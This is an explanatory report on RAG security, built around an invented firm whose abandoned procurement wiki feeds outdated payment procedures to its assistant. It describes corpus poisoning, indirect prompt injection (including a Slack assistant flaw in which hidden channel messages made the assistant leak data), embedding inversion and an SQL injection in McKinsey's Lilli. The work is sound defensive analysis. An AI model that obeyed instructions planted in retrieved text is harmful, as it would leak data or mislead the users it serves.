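# Security risks of siloed and rarely monitored data stores in retrieval-augmented generation

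## How a retrieval system turns stored documents into answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. Without retrieval, the model answers from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so it lacks any text written after its training ended or kept only on a company's own servers. RAG supplies that text when someone asks a question. Web search engines use RAG to write summaries above their results, and companies use it to build assistants that answer employees' questions from handbooks, contracts and support tickets.

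Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They attached a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and distinguished its parametric memory, the knowledge in the weights, from its non-parametric memory, the searchable text. They considered it an advantage that people can read and edit this text. This also creates a security problem, because anyone who can edit the documents can change the answers. Answers can also become wrong without an attacker if a firm stops maintaining the documents.

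### The procurement wiki

Norvale, an invented firm used as the example throughout, makes laboratory equipment. Its staff use an assistant that answers questions from several data stores. A data store is any place where an organisation keeps source documents, such as a wiki, shared drive, ticket system, mailbox or database. One of Norvale's stores is a wiki that the procurement team wrote in 2019. In 2023 the team moved its procedures into a finance handbook and stopped using the wiki, but nobody closed it. The wiki is a silo, which is a store that runs separately from the others and has its own owner, permissions and logs. Its owner on record has since left the firm.

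Under the procedure on one page of the wiki, an accounts clerk changes a supplier's bank details by copying the new account number from the supplier's email into the payment system. The handbook now requires the clerk to phone the supplier on a number already on file and get a second person's approval, because fraudsters impersonate suppliers by email to redirect payments. A clerk who follows the old page could send the supplier's payment to a fraudster.

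### Six stages from store to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from document to answer into six stages. The wiki page starts in the first stage, the source, as ordinary text with an author, a date and an edit history.

Ingestion and indexing come next. A connector, software that copies or queries documents from a data store, fetches Norvale's wiki pages every night. The system cuts each page into chunks, the passages that it will later retrieve as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An encoder, a trained neural network, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The chunks and their embeddings make up the index, the searchable copy of the documents. The assistant works from this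 copy, so an edit to the wiki affects its answers only after the connector has run again. The copy includes each page's author, date and history only if someone configured the connector to include them.

The third stage, retrieval and reranking, begins when a clerk asks how to change a supplier's bank details. The retriever ranks chunks by relevance to the question and returns the best few. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares each returned chunk more closely with the question and reorders the list.

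The system then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers: the operator's instructions, the clerk's question and the retrieved chunks. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places one trust boundary here and another at ingestion, where outside documents first enter. A sentence from the wiki that crosses both boundaries ends up in the same text as Norvale's instructions. This allows indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data.

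In the fifth stage, generation, the model writes the answer. The context strongly influences the answer, but the model's weights also contribute. On one set of test questions, when no retrieved document contained the answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

The last stage is the response and any later correction. Norvale's assistant shows its answer with a link to the wiki page. The clerk can see from the link where the procedure came from, but not whether it still holds. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that even a system with flawless citations depends on the quality of what it cites. If the clerk notices the mistake, someone has to correct or delete the wiki page and then make sure the old chunk is gone from the index.

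### The retrieval rule

Everything after the third stage depends on which chunks the retriever returns. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the usual rule as follows, where Q is the question and T is a text in the index:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

The encoder f_Q turns the question into an embedding, and the encoder f_T does the same for the text; some systems use one encoder for both. Sim measures how close the two embeddings are. The system computes the score S for each text in the index (large systems approximate this with a shortcut) and passes the k texts with the highest scores to the model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey from August 2026, still describes standard RAG this way and gives cosine similarity and the dot product as typical choices for Sim.

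Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the question was embedded as (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk as (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

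The table gives four chunks from Norvale's index with invented scores for the question "How do I change a supplier's bank details?" The assistant uses k = 3.

| Chunk | Store, date and author | Correct today? | S(Q, T) | Goes to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To change a supplier's bank details, copy the new account number from the supplier's email." | Procurement wiki, 2019, procurement team | No, out of date | 0.91 | Yes |
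| "You can change a supplier's bank details without phoning if the email looks genuine." | Comment on the wiki, 2021, unknown contractor | No, and it never was | 0.87 | Yes |
| "Suppliers can view the bank details we hold for them in the portal." | Supplier FAQ, 2024, sales team | Yes, but it does not answer the question | 0.79 | Yes |
| "Amendments to payee master data require a call to the number on file and a second approver." | Finance handbook, 2026, finance director | Yes | 0.72 | No |

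The only chunk with the right procedure is not retrieved, and the model writes its answer from two wrong texts and an irrelevant one. Truth, date and author do not affect this result because f_T takes only the words of the chunk as input. If the finance director had written the wiki page last week in the same words, it would still score 0.91. If she rewrote the handbook in the clerk's vocabulary, its score would probably rise. With k = 4, the correct chunk would reach the model, but so would the two texts that contradict it.

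A good encoder might well place "payee master data" close to "supplier's bank details", so invented scores prove little about real retrievers, but measurements of real ones point the same way. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 retrievers and rerankers with the language models they were derived from. Each test item offered one true sentence and three near-copies, each with a single error. The language models picked the true sentence 60–70% of the time, while the retrievers typically managed 25–35%, and guessing would give 25%. When GPT-4.1 reworded the true sentences to look less like the question, the two models tested this way picked the true sentence in only around 30% of the items they had previously got right. The test is harsh because retrievers are trained to find passages on a topic, not to spot one altered word, but a single altered word or account number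 can make a safe procedure dangerous.

A document's surface features can outweigh whether it contains the answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, to documents that repeated the name in the question or matched its exact spelling, and to documents with the matching sentence near the top. When decoys combined these features but left out the answer, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models given the retrievers' preferred documents performed 34% worse than with no documents. The decoys were artificial, so the figure describes a worst case, but a short old wiki page that opens with the words of the question has several of the same features by accident.

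Similarity scores also don't show which version of a document is current. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions score almost identically against a question about the deadline.

Operators can change the ranking rule. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) adds a term to the score that favours recent text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each similarity score by a weight for the type of source. If Norvale gave the handbook and the FAQ a weight of 0.9 and the wiki 0.5, the handbook chunk would score 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.65 and the wiki procedure 0.91 × 0.5 = 0.46. The correct text would then enter the top three, and the contractor's comment would drop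 out. When the researchers tested source weights in a small trial with 120 health documents and ten questions, the average share of planted falsehoods in the top five fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. The method also requires somebody to judge each source and label it correctly, and nobody at Norvale has looked at the wiki since 2023.

### Text in the index and text in the weights

A false statement can also enter a language model through its training data, which calls for a different remedy than a false statement in a data store. To poison training data, an attacker has to insert the text before a training run, which then changes the model's weights. Writing to a data store leaves the weights unchanged. Zou and colleagues stress that their attack poisons the training data of neither the language model nor the retriever. The false text can take effect as soon as the system has indexed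 it and someone asks a question that retrieves it.

An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how closely answers can follow the index. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed in between. They asked the same trained system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index in turn.

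| | Index from 2016 | Index from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the leaders of 2016 | 70% | 12% |
| Correct for the leaders of 2018 | 4% | 68% |

The model was not retrained between the runs, so replacing the index is a convenient way to update a system, as the paper points out. The 4% result also shows what happens when operators leave an old index in place. The system names the previous office-holder, and nothing in the model corrects the error. The language model in that experiment had 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards. A newer model may resist an outdated passage more often when its weights hold better information, but they usually hold no information about a private firm's internal procedures.

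The same mechanism allows repair, because an operator can delete a document from an index. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that when developers compress a body of knowledge into weights, they must retrain or rebuild that part of the system to revise it. Norvale could in principle remove the bad procedure in an afternoon, but someone must first discover it and find every copy. Until then, it can persist in the store and keep affecting answers, as Nouyep and colleagues observe of poisoned text in general.

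### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers commonly classify harms by whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues apply this classification to RAG. Integrity fails when an attacker makes the system retrieve, state or act on content the attacker chose. Planting false documents to do this is called corpus poisoning. Availability fails when the system refuses or cannot answer legitimate questions, for instance because a planted text triggers a refusal. Confidentiality fails when someone extracts or infers protected content from the store. Such leaks can occur through the retrieved text, but *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy and Chalapathi, 2026) also lists the index and the logs of users' questions as routes.

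These definitions assume an attacker, but Norvale's wiki page can mislead people without one. The procurement team wrote it in good faith, and it was correct in 2019. A clerk who acts on it today is misled just as they would be by a forgery, so neglect is as much an integrity problem as sabotage.

Published research covers the three properties unevenly. Nouyep and colleagues catalogued 41 risks from 43 publications. They assigned 20 to integrity, 17 to confidentiality and one to availability, and the other three involve more than one property. These counts show what researchers have written about, not how often each kind of failure happens in working systems.

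### What neglect might add

Every system that follows the retrieval rule has this weakness, however well people maintain the documents. An attacker who places a well-worded falsehood in a carefully edited store may still succeed. The published attacks mostly demonstrate this common weakness. Zou and colleagues, for example, planted texts among 2.7 million passages of a standard research collection, but did not vary how well the store was maintained. High success rates in such experiments are therefore weak evidence about abandoned stores in particular.

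Upkeep may still matter. Nouyep and colleagues' method for assessing a deployment rates four poisoning risks as less likely when all documents come from trusted internal sources. That is reasonable for the finance handbook. But the wiki would get the same lower rating just because it is internal, even though Zou and colleagues point out that an insider can write to a private company database. There is also little research on protecting the store. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 cover attacks that start with the store's content, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on defences there.

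Every retrieval system has this weakness, even if its store is well monitored. To blame neglect for a bad answer, one would have to show that harmful text gets into an unmonitored store more easily, stays there longer, or is harder to trace and remove than in a monitored one.

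## Who owns, edits and watches isolated data stores

Norvale's procurement wiki ended up unmonitored through a series of ordinary events rather than a deliberate decision, and none of those events would have looked like a security problem at the time.

### How a store becomes unwatched

The wiki's owner used to receive an email whenever someone edited a page. She also approved requests for access and knew which pages people relied on. After she left the firm, the IT department closed her account, and the edit notices now go to a mailbox that nobody opens. The wiki kept running because Norvale renews the wiki's licence along with its other software licences.

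Access rights piled up in the meantime. The contractor who left the wrong comment in 2021 had an account for a four-month project, but nobody set an end date, so it still works. A link that a buyer once sent to a supplier's engineer so he could edit a specification also still works. The wiki's settings show that the link exists but not why, so an administrator who finds it today can't easily tell whether deleting it would break something. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of privacy risks in RAG, observes that in many document stores, unlike structured databases, people manage access by hand, which makes misconfigurations more likely.

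Norvale's security team could still catch a strange edit if it saw one, but the wiki, mail server, ticket system and shared drive each keep a separate log with its own format and usernames. Organisations manage 89 online applications on average, according to a 2026 report by Thales, which sells data security products. The summary of the report on the trade news site ExecutiveBiz doesn't give the sample size. If even half of those applications keep separate logs, a team trying to find out who changed a sentence could have more than 40 logs to search.

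The neglect did little damage while hardly anyone opened the wiki. Then an administrator connected it to the assistant, perhaps by ticking a box that covered every wiki in the firm. Now a clerk who has never heard of the procurement wiki gets its text in reply to an ordinary question. The people who wrote the pages may not know that the assistant uses them. *SoK* notes that authors put personal data into documents without realising that a RAG system will later index them.

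In some products, a new source can become available to employees without anyone at the firm choosing it. itelio's *Manage and deploy user-level connectors in Microsoft 365 admin center* reproduces a Microsoft notice about connectors for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each of these connectors is restricted to administrators for its first seven days, after which employees can use it unless an administrator has disabled it. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes a feature that lets individual employees connect the ticket system Jira and the wiki software Confluence with their own credentials. The feature covers content the employee can already open, so the added risk to confidentiality seems modest, but this limit does not keep out inaccurate pages.

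### Who can put text into a store

Text can enter Norvale's stores in at least six ways. The table's last column is a reasoned guess about who would notice a harmful change.

| Way in | Who can write | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Anyone with edit rights | Colleagues who use the page, or an owner who reads the edit notices; on the old wiki, nobody |
| Contractors | Current contractors, and former ones whose accounts still work | The manager who hired them, if she still works there and knows about the account |
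| Tickets and web forms | Any customer, or anyone posing as one | The support agent who handles the ticket; after it closes, probably nobody |
| Email | Anyone who knows an address | The recipient; in a shared mailbox, perhaps nobody |
| Synced websites | Whoever runs the site, or whoever takes it over | The site's owner; Norvale receives no notice |
| Compromised accounts | Whoever has the password | The real account holder, if she sees edits she didn't make; if she has left, nobody |

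Neglect probably matters most for edits made by employees, contractors and compromised accounts. An attentive owner gets a notice of each edit and can recognise an odd one, such as a 2026 change to a payment procedure by a contractor whose project ended in 2021.

Isolation makes less difference for tickets, email and synced websites, because few people check these for accuracy even in a well-run firm. A support agent reads a ticket to solve the customer's problem and has little reason to consider how its text might affect a later answer. Some operators index such text on purpose. UpGuard (2025), a security company, found a server that apparently belonged to an e-commerce service. Its owner had loaded customer support chats into the database behind a chatbot, seemingly so that the chatbot could learn from earlier conversations. Anything a customer had typed, true or false, could then appear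 in an answer to someone else.

A store in daily use can also contain text that most of its readers have never seen. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) recounts how, in August 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in the assistant of the workplace chat service Slack. Any member of a workspace could post in a public channel, and the assistant could retrieve the message for a colleague who had never joined it. An attacker could hide instructions in such a message to make the assistant leak data. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, which limits the danger, although a contractor's forgotten account would be enough. Slack patched the flaw on the day it acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

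### Oversharing

In 2021, Norvale's personnel department saved a spreadsheet of salaries on the shared drive. Two managers needed it, and the quickest way to share it was to give everyone in the company access. For five years nobody else opened the file, because nobody else knew the folder existed. Then a technician asked the assistant what laboratory engineers earn at Norvale, and the assistant answered from the spreadsheet.

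This is oversharing, where the assistant shows people files that they could always open but would never have found. The permission system correctly lets the technician see the text, because everyone is allowed to read the spreadsheet. The mistake was made in 2021, when the personnel department set the permission to "everyone" but meant only two people, and no filter in the index can detect that.

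Connectors can introduce the same mistake across a whole store. An administrator setting one up chooses who may see the content, and Microsoft warns that accidentally granting access to "Everyone" can expose sensitive material. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a related error. Developers often give the program that reads SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, permission to read every site in the organisation. If the program then copies the text without the permissions, the index holds all of it with no record of who may see what.

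The assistant largely reveals a fault that already existed and that an ordinary search box would also have revealed. A determined employee could have searched the drive for "salary" in 2021. But keyword search requires the employee to guess a word in the file and then open it, whereas a retriever can match a casual question to a spreadsheet that uses different words, and the assistant can give the figure directly. The technician might not even have been looking for anyone's pay. The right repair is to correct the permission on the file, because restricting the assistant alone would leave the file open to anyone who finds the folder.

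### When copied permissions go out of date

Many systems store each document's access list, which names the people and groups allowed to open it, in the index with the text so that the assistant doesn't reveal restricted documents. When a user asks a question, the system checks the user's identity against these lists and considers only the chunks that user may read. Microsoft's engineers advise filtering before any text leaves the index, because an application that filters afterwards has already received the restricted text.

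A copied access list becomes outdated when the original changes. Suppose the connector copies Norvale's access lists at 2:00 every night. At 9:05 on Monday, a manager moves an accountant to the sales team and removes her access to the finance folder. SharePoint blocks her from the folder from then on, but the assistant keeps answering her from its contents until 2:00 on Tuesday, 16 hours and 55 minutes later. If every update succeeds, the longest possible delay is roughly the interval between permission updates plus the time an update takes. A failed update on a store that nobody watches extends the delay until somebody notices.

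Filtering at query time does not solve this by itself, because the system may check the clerk's request against permissions that are a day old. To avoid this, it must also check the current permissions at the source. The products below differ in whether they do so. The table is based on the companies' own documentation, not independent tests.

| Product | What it checks when a user asks | When a withdrawn permission takes effect |
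|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search with an indexed copy of SharePoint (preview) | Access lists copied into the index | At the next successful indexing run if the file has its own permissions; after an explicit refresh if it inherits them |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors, before a 2026 change | Copied access lists | At the next full crawl, by default daily for most connectors |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors, after the change | Copied access lists | Sooner, but the roadmap gives no interval |
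| Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base with SharePoint | Copied access lists, then SharePoint itself | Typically within about two minutes |

Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, its search service for developers, includes an easily overlooked rule about inherited permissions. A SharePoint file has the permissions of its folder or site unless someone sets them separately. If Norvale withdraws the sales team's access to the whole finance site, the copied permission lists for files that inherit from the site stay the same until an administrator starts a refresh. Scheduled runs won't update them, so in this probably common case the old permissions can remain in the copies indefinitely if nobody knows the rule.

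Copilot's connectors have had a different gap, which is that incremental crawls, which read only what has changed in a source, do not process permission updates, according to Microsoft's FAQ. For one connector, the default is an incremental crawl every 15 minutes and a full crawl, which reads the entire source, every day. An administrator who saw "every 15 minutes" on the settings page could easily assume that permissions were updated that often, when they might be a day out of date. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) announced more frequent permission updates and listed July 2026 for general availability.

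According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Amazon's system first uses the copied lists to choose candidate documents, then checks with SharePoint whether the user can currently open each one. The live check catches a withdrawn permission within minutes. A newly granted permission may not take effect until the next crawl, because the old list keeps the document out of the candidates, but this delay is safer than a delay in withdrawing access.

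If the live check's certificate expires, SharePoint rejects every request, and the system leaves out the documents without showing an error. This protects secrets but can make answers less accurate. Suppose Norvale kept the finance handbook in SharePoint behind this check and the old wiki in a source without one. An expired certificate would remove the correct procedure from the assistant's sources and leave the wrong one, and the clerk would see what looked like a normal answer.

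AWS states that its filter "is not authorization". The service does not verify who is asking, so Norvale's own application has to do that and pass on the user's email address. If it passes the wrong address, the filter applies the wrong person's permissions. Microsoft's engineers advise against identifying people by email address, because addresses change, and recommend permanent account numbers instead. Another option is to query SharePoint directly and keep no copy of the documents. Microsoft offers a connection that does this and applies SharePoint's document permissions without extra configuration, although the assistant then depends on SharePoint being available.

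Permissions can also be lost when documents are split into chunks. A document's label has to be copied to each chunk, and in Azure AI Search an administrator must configure this for sensitivity labels such as "confidential". Otherwise, Microsoft says, the system does not filter the chunks by label. Azure AI Search also supports only 1,000 access list entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it may not enforce entries beyond that limit.

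The connector also needs its own account, often a powerful one. According to Azure's documentation, its connector needs the Sites.FullControl.All permission to read SharePoint's access lists, and that permission covers every site in the organisation. Amazon's connector and the system Microsoft's engineers built for their customer can both work with permissions for selected sites. Norvale would have to watch this account as carefully as an administrator's, because someone who stole it could do far more than edit a wiki.

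All of these checks cover read access. They correctly establish that the clerk may see the procurement wiki, but they do not test whether the contractor should still be able to edit it. A firm could synchronise its permissions perfectly and still show the clerk the contractor's comment.

### The index is also a data store

The index holds copies of text from many stores, so anyone who can read it directly can see that text without permission to access the original stores. Developers often keep the index in a vector database, which is built to search embeddings. Orca Security, which sells tools for finding exposed databases, points out that vector databases usually store the original text next to the embeddings and that many have no password protection until a developer turns it on.

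Chroma, a free vector database, requires no login by default. In April 2025, UpGuard researchers found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet and tried to list and read the collections in each. About 35% (406) returned some data without a password. The rest rejected the requests or were empty.

Most of the 406 databases contained little of interest. UpGuard describes them mainly as experiments, though a few seemed to serve working chatbots, such as those for hotels and rented flats. The most notable leak exposed personal data of people who design for the graphics company Canva. UpGuard sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to find such exposures, and its admission that most were trivial makes the report more believable. The survey counts only databases open to anyone on the internet, whereas an index like Norvale's would normally be on an internal network.

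Orca's researchers searched several brands of vector database and reported finding medical records, identity numbers and passwords, but they don't say how many databases they examined. In one case, a company had indexed its support tickets, including some in which customers had sent their passwords to support staff. Anyone who found the database could read these passwords, and the researchers used them to log in to the customers' accounts on other services.

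Open databases are often writable too. UpGuard demonstrated on a Chroma database how an intruder could add misleading documents, delete correct ones and replace others with text that sends users to the intruder's website. An intruder who did this to Norvale's index would leave no trace in the wiki's edit history, because the wiki would be unchanged. Someone comparing the assistant's answer with the wiki page might notice the difference, but they could find out when the index was changed only from the database's own log, if the database keeps one.

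An index also needs ordinary upkeep. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording which encoder produced each embedding, because scores between embeddings from different encoders are meaningless. If someone replaces the encoder and forgets to rebuild part of the index, the retriever returns worse results without raising an error.

### What stolen embeddings reveal

If a firm stores only the embeddings in the database and keeps the text elsewhere, an attacker who breaches the database can still recover part of the text through an attack called embedding inversion.

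The attacker wants a model g that reverses the encoder f_T, so that g(f_T(T)) is close to the original text T. The attacker computes embeddings for a large collection of ordinary texts with the same encoder, trains g to produce each text from its embedding, and then applies g to the stolen embeddings. Schneider reports that earlier research recovered 50–70% of the original words, and that later work, presented in 2024, did not need direct access to the original encoder because it trained on a substitute.

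An old procedure on Norvale's wiki reads, "To change a supplier's bank details, copy the new account number from the supplier's email." An attacker who recovered 60% of its 15 words might get "change supplier's bank details copy account number supplier's email", which is enough to learn how Norvale handles payments and how to defraud it. These nine words were chosen to illustrate the risk, and a real attack would recover some useless ones, though Schneider says that names and technical terms are especially easy to recover. An exact bank account number is probably harder to recover, since one wrong digit makes it useless. The published range also won't hold for every encoder and chunk length.

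An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular document is in the index without recovering any of its words, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this as a separate risk. The mere presence of a file named after a planned takeover or a disciplinary case could be a secret. The same work concludes that the embeddings need their own access rights and a separate network, and that operators should separately protect the table linking embeddings to documents. In the databases that Orca describes, an intruder would not need to invert the embeddings, because the text is stored beside them.

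### The flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an AI assistant that answers staff questions using the firm's research. On 9 March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which claims that an automated agent gained read and write access to Lilli's entire production database within two hours. McKinsey has confirmed part of this account.

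According to CodeWall, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 entry points to Lilli's software, 22 of which required no login. One of these stored users' search queries in the database. It handled the values safely but inserted the field names directly into a database command, so the agent could write its own commands in place of a field name. This flaw, called SQL injection, long predates language models. CodeWall says the agent could reach 3.68 million document chunks and the instructions that control Lilli's answers, and that an attacker could have rewritten those instructions.

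McKinsey (2026) confirmed two days later that a researcher had reported a vulnerability in Lilli and that the firm had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention chunks, writable instructions or any of CodeWall's numbers. CodeWall's founder told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication. That would lend the numbers some support, but CodeWall is the only source for this claim.

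*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, considers the flaw credible and the scale unproven. It distinguishes between the records an intruder could have reached, those the agent opened, and those it took away. CodeWall mostly describes the first group and McKinsey's statement concerns the second, so both accounts could be accurate. The commentary also rejects CodeWall's claim that changing the instructions would leave no trace in the logs, because logging depends on how a firm sets up its database.

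By CodeWall's count, more than 70% of McKinsey's staff used Lilli, and the firm tested it regularly, so it was not an abandoned store. Yet CodeWall also says that Lilli had been running for over two years without McKinsey's own scanners finding any issues. If that is right, a busy and well-funded system can still have an entry point that nobody monitors, and regular use by thousands of people does little to reveal it.

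### How common neglected stores are

Norvale's problem is a store that has lost its owner, and the available figures mostly don't measure how common that is. Thales's average of 89 applications indicates how many places may hold a firm's text, but not how many of them lack an owner. UpGuard counted databases without a password, but some of these may have had attentive owners who were running an experiment. Both figures come from security vendors.

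Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned the internet for servers that exchange medical images, then rescanned the exposed ones over five months. About half showed no sign of maintenance in that time. These servers are not part of RAG systems, and their operators had already made the mistake of leaving them open to the internet, so the share among ordinary company wikis could be much lower. A server can also work well for five months without visible changes, so their absence doesn't prove neglect. Still, the researchers observed the servers directly, whereas a survey depends on what managers know about their own stores, and they are unlikely to report a wiki that everyone has forgotten.

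Counts of exposed databases can be too high because scans can mistake decoy servers, which security researchers run to attract and study attackers, for real ones. In the same study, Yaben and colleagues warn that decoys and similar artefacts have inflated published estimates for medical image servers. UpGuard does not mention removing decoys from its 1,170 databases, so the number of real ones may be smaller.

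Yaben and colleagues also reported exposed servers to the people responsible for them. The reports led to only modest, short-term repairs, even though the servers could reveal patients' data. An administrator who discovers Norvale's procurement wiki and writes to its listed owner would achieve even less, because the message would go to the mailbox that nobody opens.

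## Outdated and contradictory documents

Norvale's index contains both the 2019 wiki page and the handbook that replaced it. The finance team knows about the replacement, but nobody recorded it in either document, so nothing in the index links the two procedures.

Copies of outdated documents make this problem worse. In 2020 a buyer pasted the wiki procedure into training slides on the shared drive, and a support agent saved it as a reply template in the ticket system. When finance changed the procedure, it updated the handbook but had no list of the copies. If the connectors index the wiki page, the slides and the template, these can fill all three places in the context, so the model receives only the wrong instruction.

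Deleting an outdated wiki page may not remove its chunks from the index. A connector that fetches only new and changed pages won't detect the deletion unless the store also reports deletions. The chunks then remain as orphans, with no source document. A user who follows the assistant's link to the page gets an error and can't check its date or author.

When an author or journal withdraws a text, the copy in the store stays the same. Suppose Norvale's engineers saved a journal article about solvents in 2020 and the journal retracted it in 2022. The retraction notice is on the journal's website but not in the saved file. Even if someone stamped "retracted" on the file's first page, a chunk from page six would not include the stamp.

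### Why search returns the old text

Similarity scores ignore dates, as the bank-details example showed. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (*HoH*, 2025) measured how often searches return outdated text as a result. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and generated 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They then built a search engine over current and historical versions of the articles and tested it with 10,000 of the questions.

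When the engine ranked pages only by matching words, its top five results included an outdated page for 88% of the questions and a page with the current answer for 87%. When the researchers lowered the scores of older pages, the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five fell to 50%, but the share with a current answer also fell, to 70%, probably because newer pages on other subjects moved up the list. Retrievers based on embeddings had the same weakness, and the one that found a greater number of current passages also found more outdated ones.

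A reranker can read a document's date if the system adds it to the text, but this doesn't solve the problem. *FRESCO* (An, Lee et al., 2026) tested 19 rerankers on passages labelled with their dates, taken from old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. Each question had one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, which were either obsolete or current but without the answer. Of the wrong passages that the rerankers placed above the correct one, 84–98% were obsolete. This range may overstate the problem, because it depends on how many of the 50 were obsolete. If 90% were, a random ranking would also give about 90%. Still, even the best reranker often failed to put the correct passage first.

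### Adding the date to the score

With its default weights, the recency-weighted score from *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* is:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age / half-life)

The half-life is the time the recency part takes to fall by half, and it defaults to 14 days. The table applies the formula to the four chunks from Norvale's index, using their invented similarity scores.

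| Chunk | Similarity | Age | Score, half-life 14 days | Score, half-life 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki procedure | 0.91 | 7 years | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Contractor's comment | 0.87 | 5 years | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Supplier FAQ | 0.79 | 2 years | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Finance handbook | 0.72 | 6 months | 0.50 | 0.72 |

With a half-life of 14 days, the order doesn't change. That setting may suit news, but it gives a six-month-old handbook about the same low recency score as a seven-year-old wiki. With a half-life of one year, the handbook moves to first place and the contractor's comment drops out of the top three. The wiki procedure stays in the top three, so the model now receives both the old and the new procedure.

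The formula can also only reorder the chunks it receives. Many systems first pick a short list by similarity and then apply the recency term, but according to the paper, the newest relevant text is often missing from that list.

### What models do with both versions

The model now receives the clerk's question along with both procedures. It might follow the handbook or the wiki, or it might merge the two and tell her to copy the number from the email and ask a colleague to approve it, which leaves out the phone call that would expose a fraudster. Because the handbook chunk refers to "payee master data" and never mentions suppliers, the model might also treat the two texts as procedures for different tasks.

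Ouyang and colleagues tested this situation with three models released in 2024. They told each model the current date, gave the date of every passage, and instructed the model to prefer the newest information. Another model graded the answers as correct, missing or harmful (wrong or misleading). The table compares two sets of four passages, both of which included the current answer. In the first set, the other three passages were on a similar subject but did not contain an answer. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of those three.

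| Model | Correct without outdated passage | Correct with it | Harmful without outdated passage | Harmful with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage roughly tripled the largest model's harmful answers and hurt the smaller models more, even though the correct answer was always in the context too. When the system retrieved only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers. When the context contained neither outdated nor current passages, they more often responded that they didn't know.

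The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the effect differed by model. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 42% and 70%, so an operator who chose the best order for one model could make the other less accurate.

Outdated text can lower a model's accuracy even when it is labelled as old. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model 130 questions about facts that had changed in software projects. The model answered 95% correctly when the context contained only the current value, but 85% when the context said that the value "was A; is now B". This was a single run by one company researcher with a small model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that Norvale should keep the old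 procedure out of the context when it can, and show it only to someone who asks about the past.

Documents can contradict each other even when neither is a newer version of the other. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (*Contradictions in Context*, 2025) asked five open models questions about 1,476 medicines and gave them abstracts of medical papers published between 1975 and 2025. They scored the answers by counting the words shared with official Australian leaflets. They reported that the score fell by 18.2% on average when they replaced the most similar abstracts with the most contradictory ones, but the scores in their own table give a drop of about 13%. Using the least contradictory abstracts instead also lowered the score, by about 9%. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from using less relevant abstracts, and the study is weak evidence that contradiction itself does much harm.

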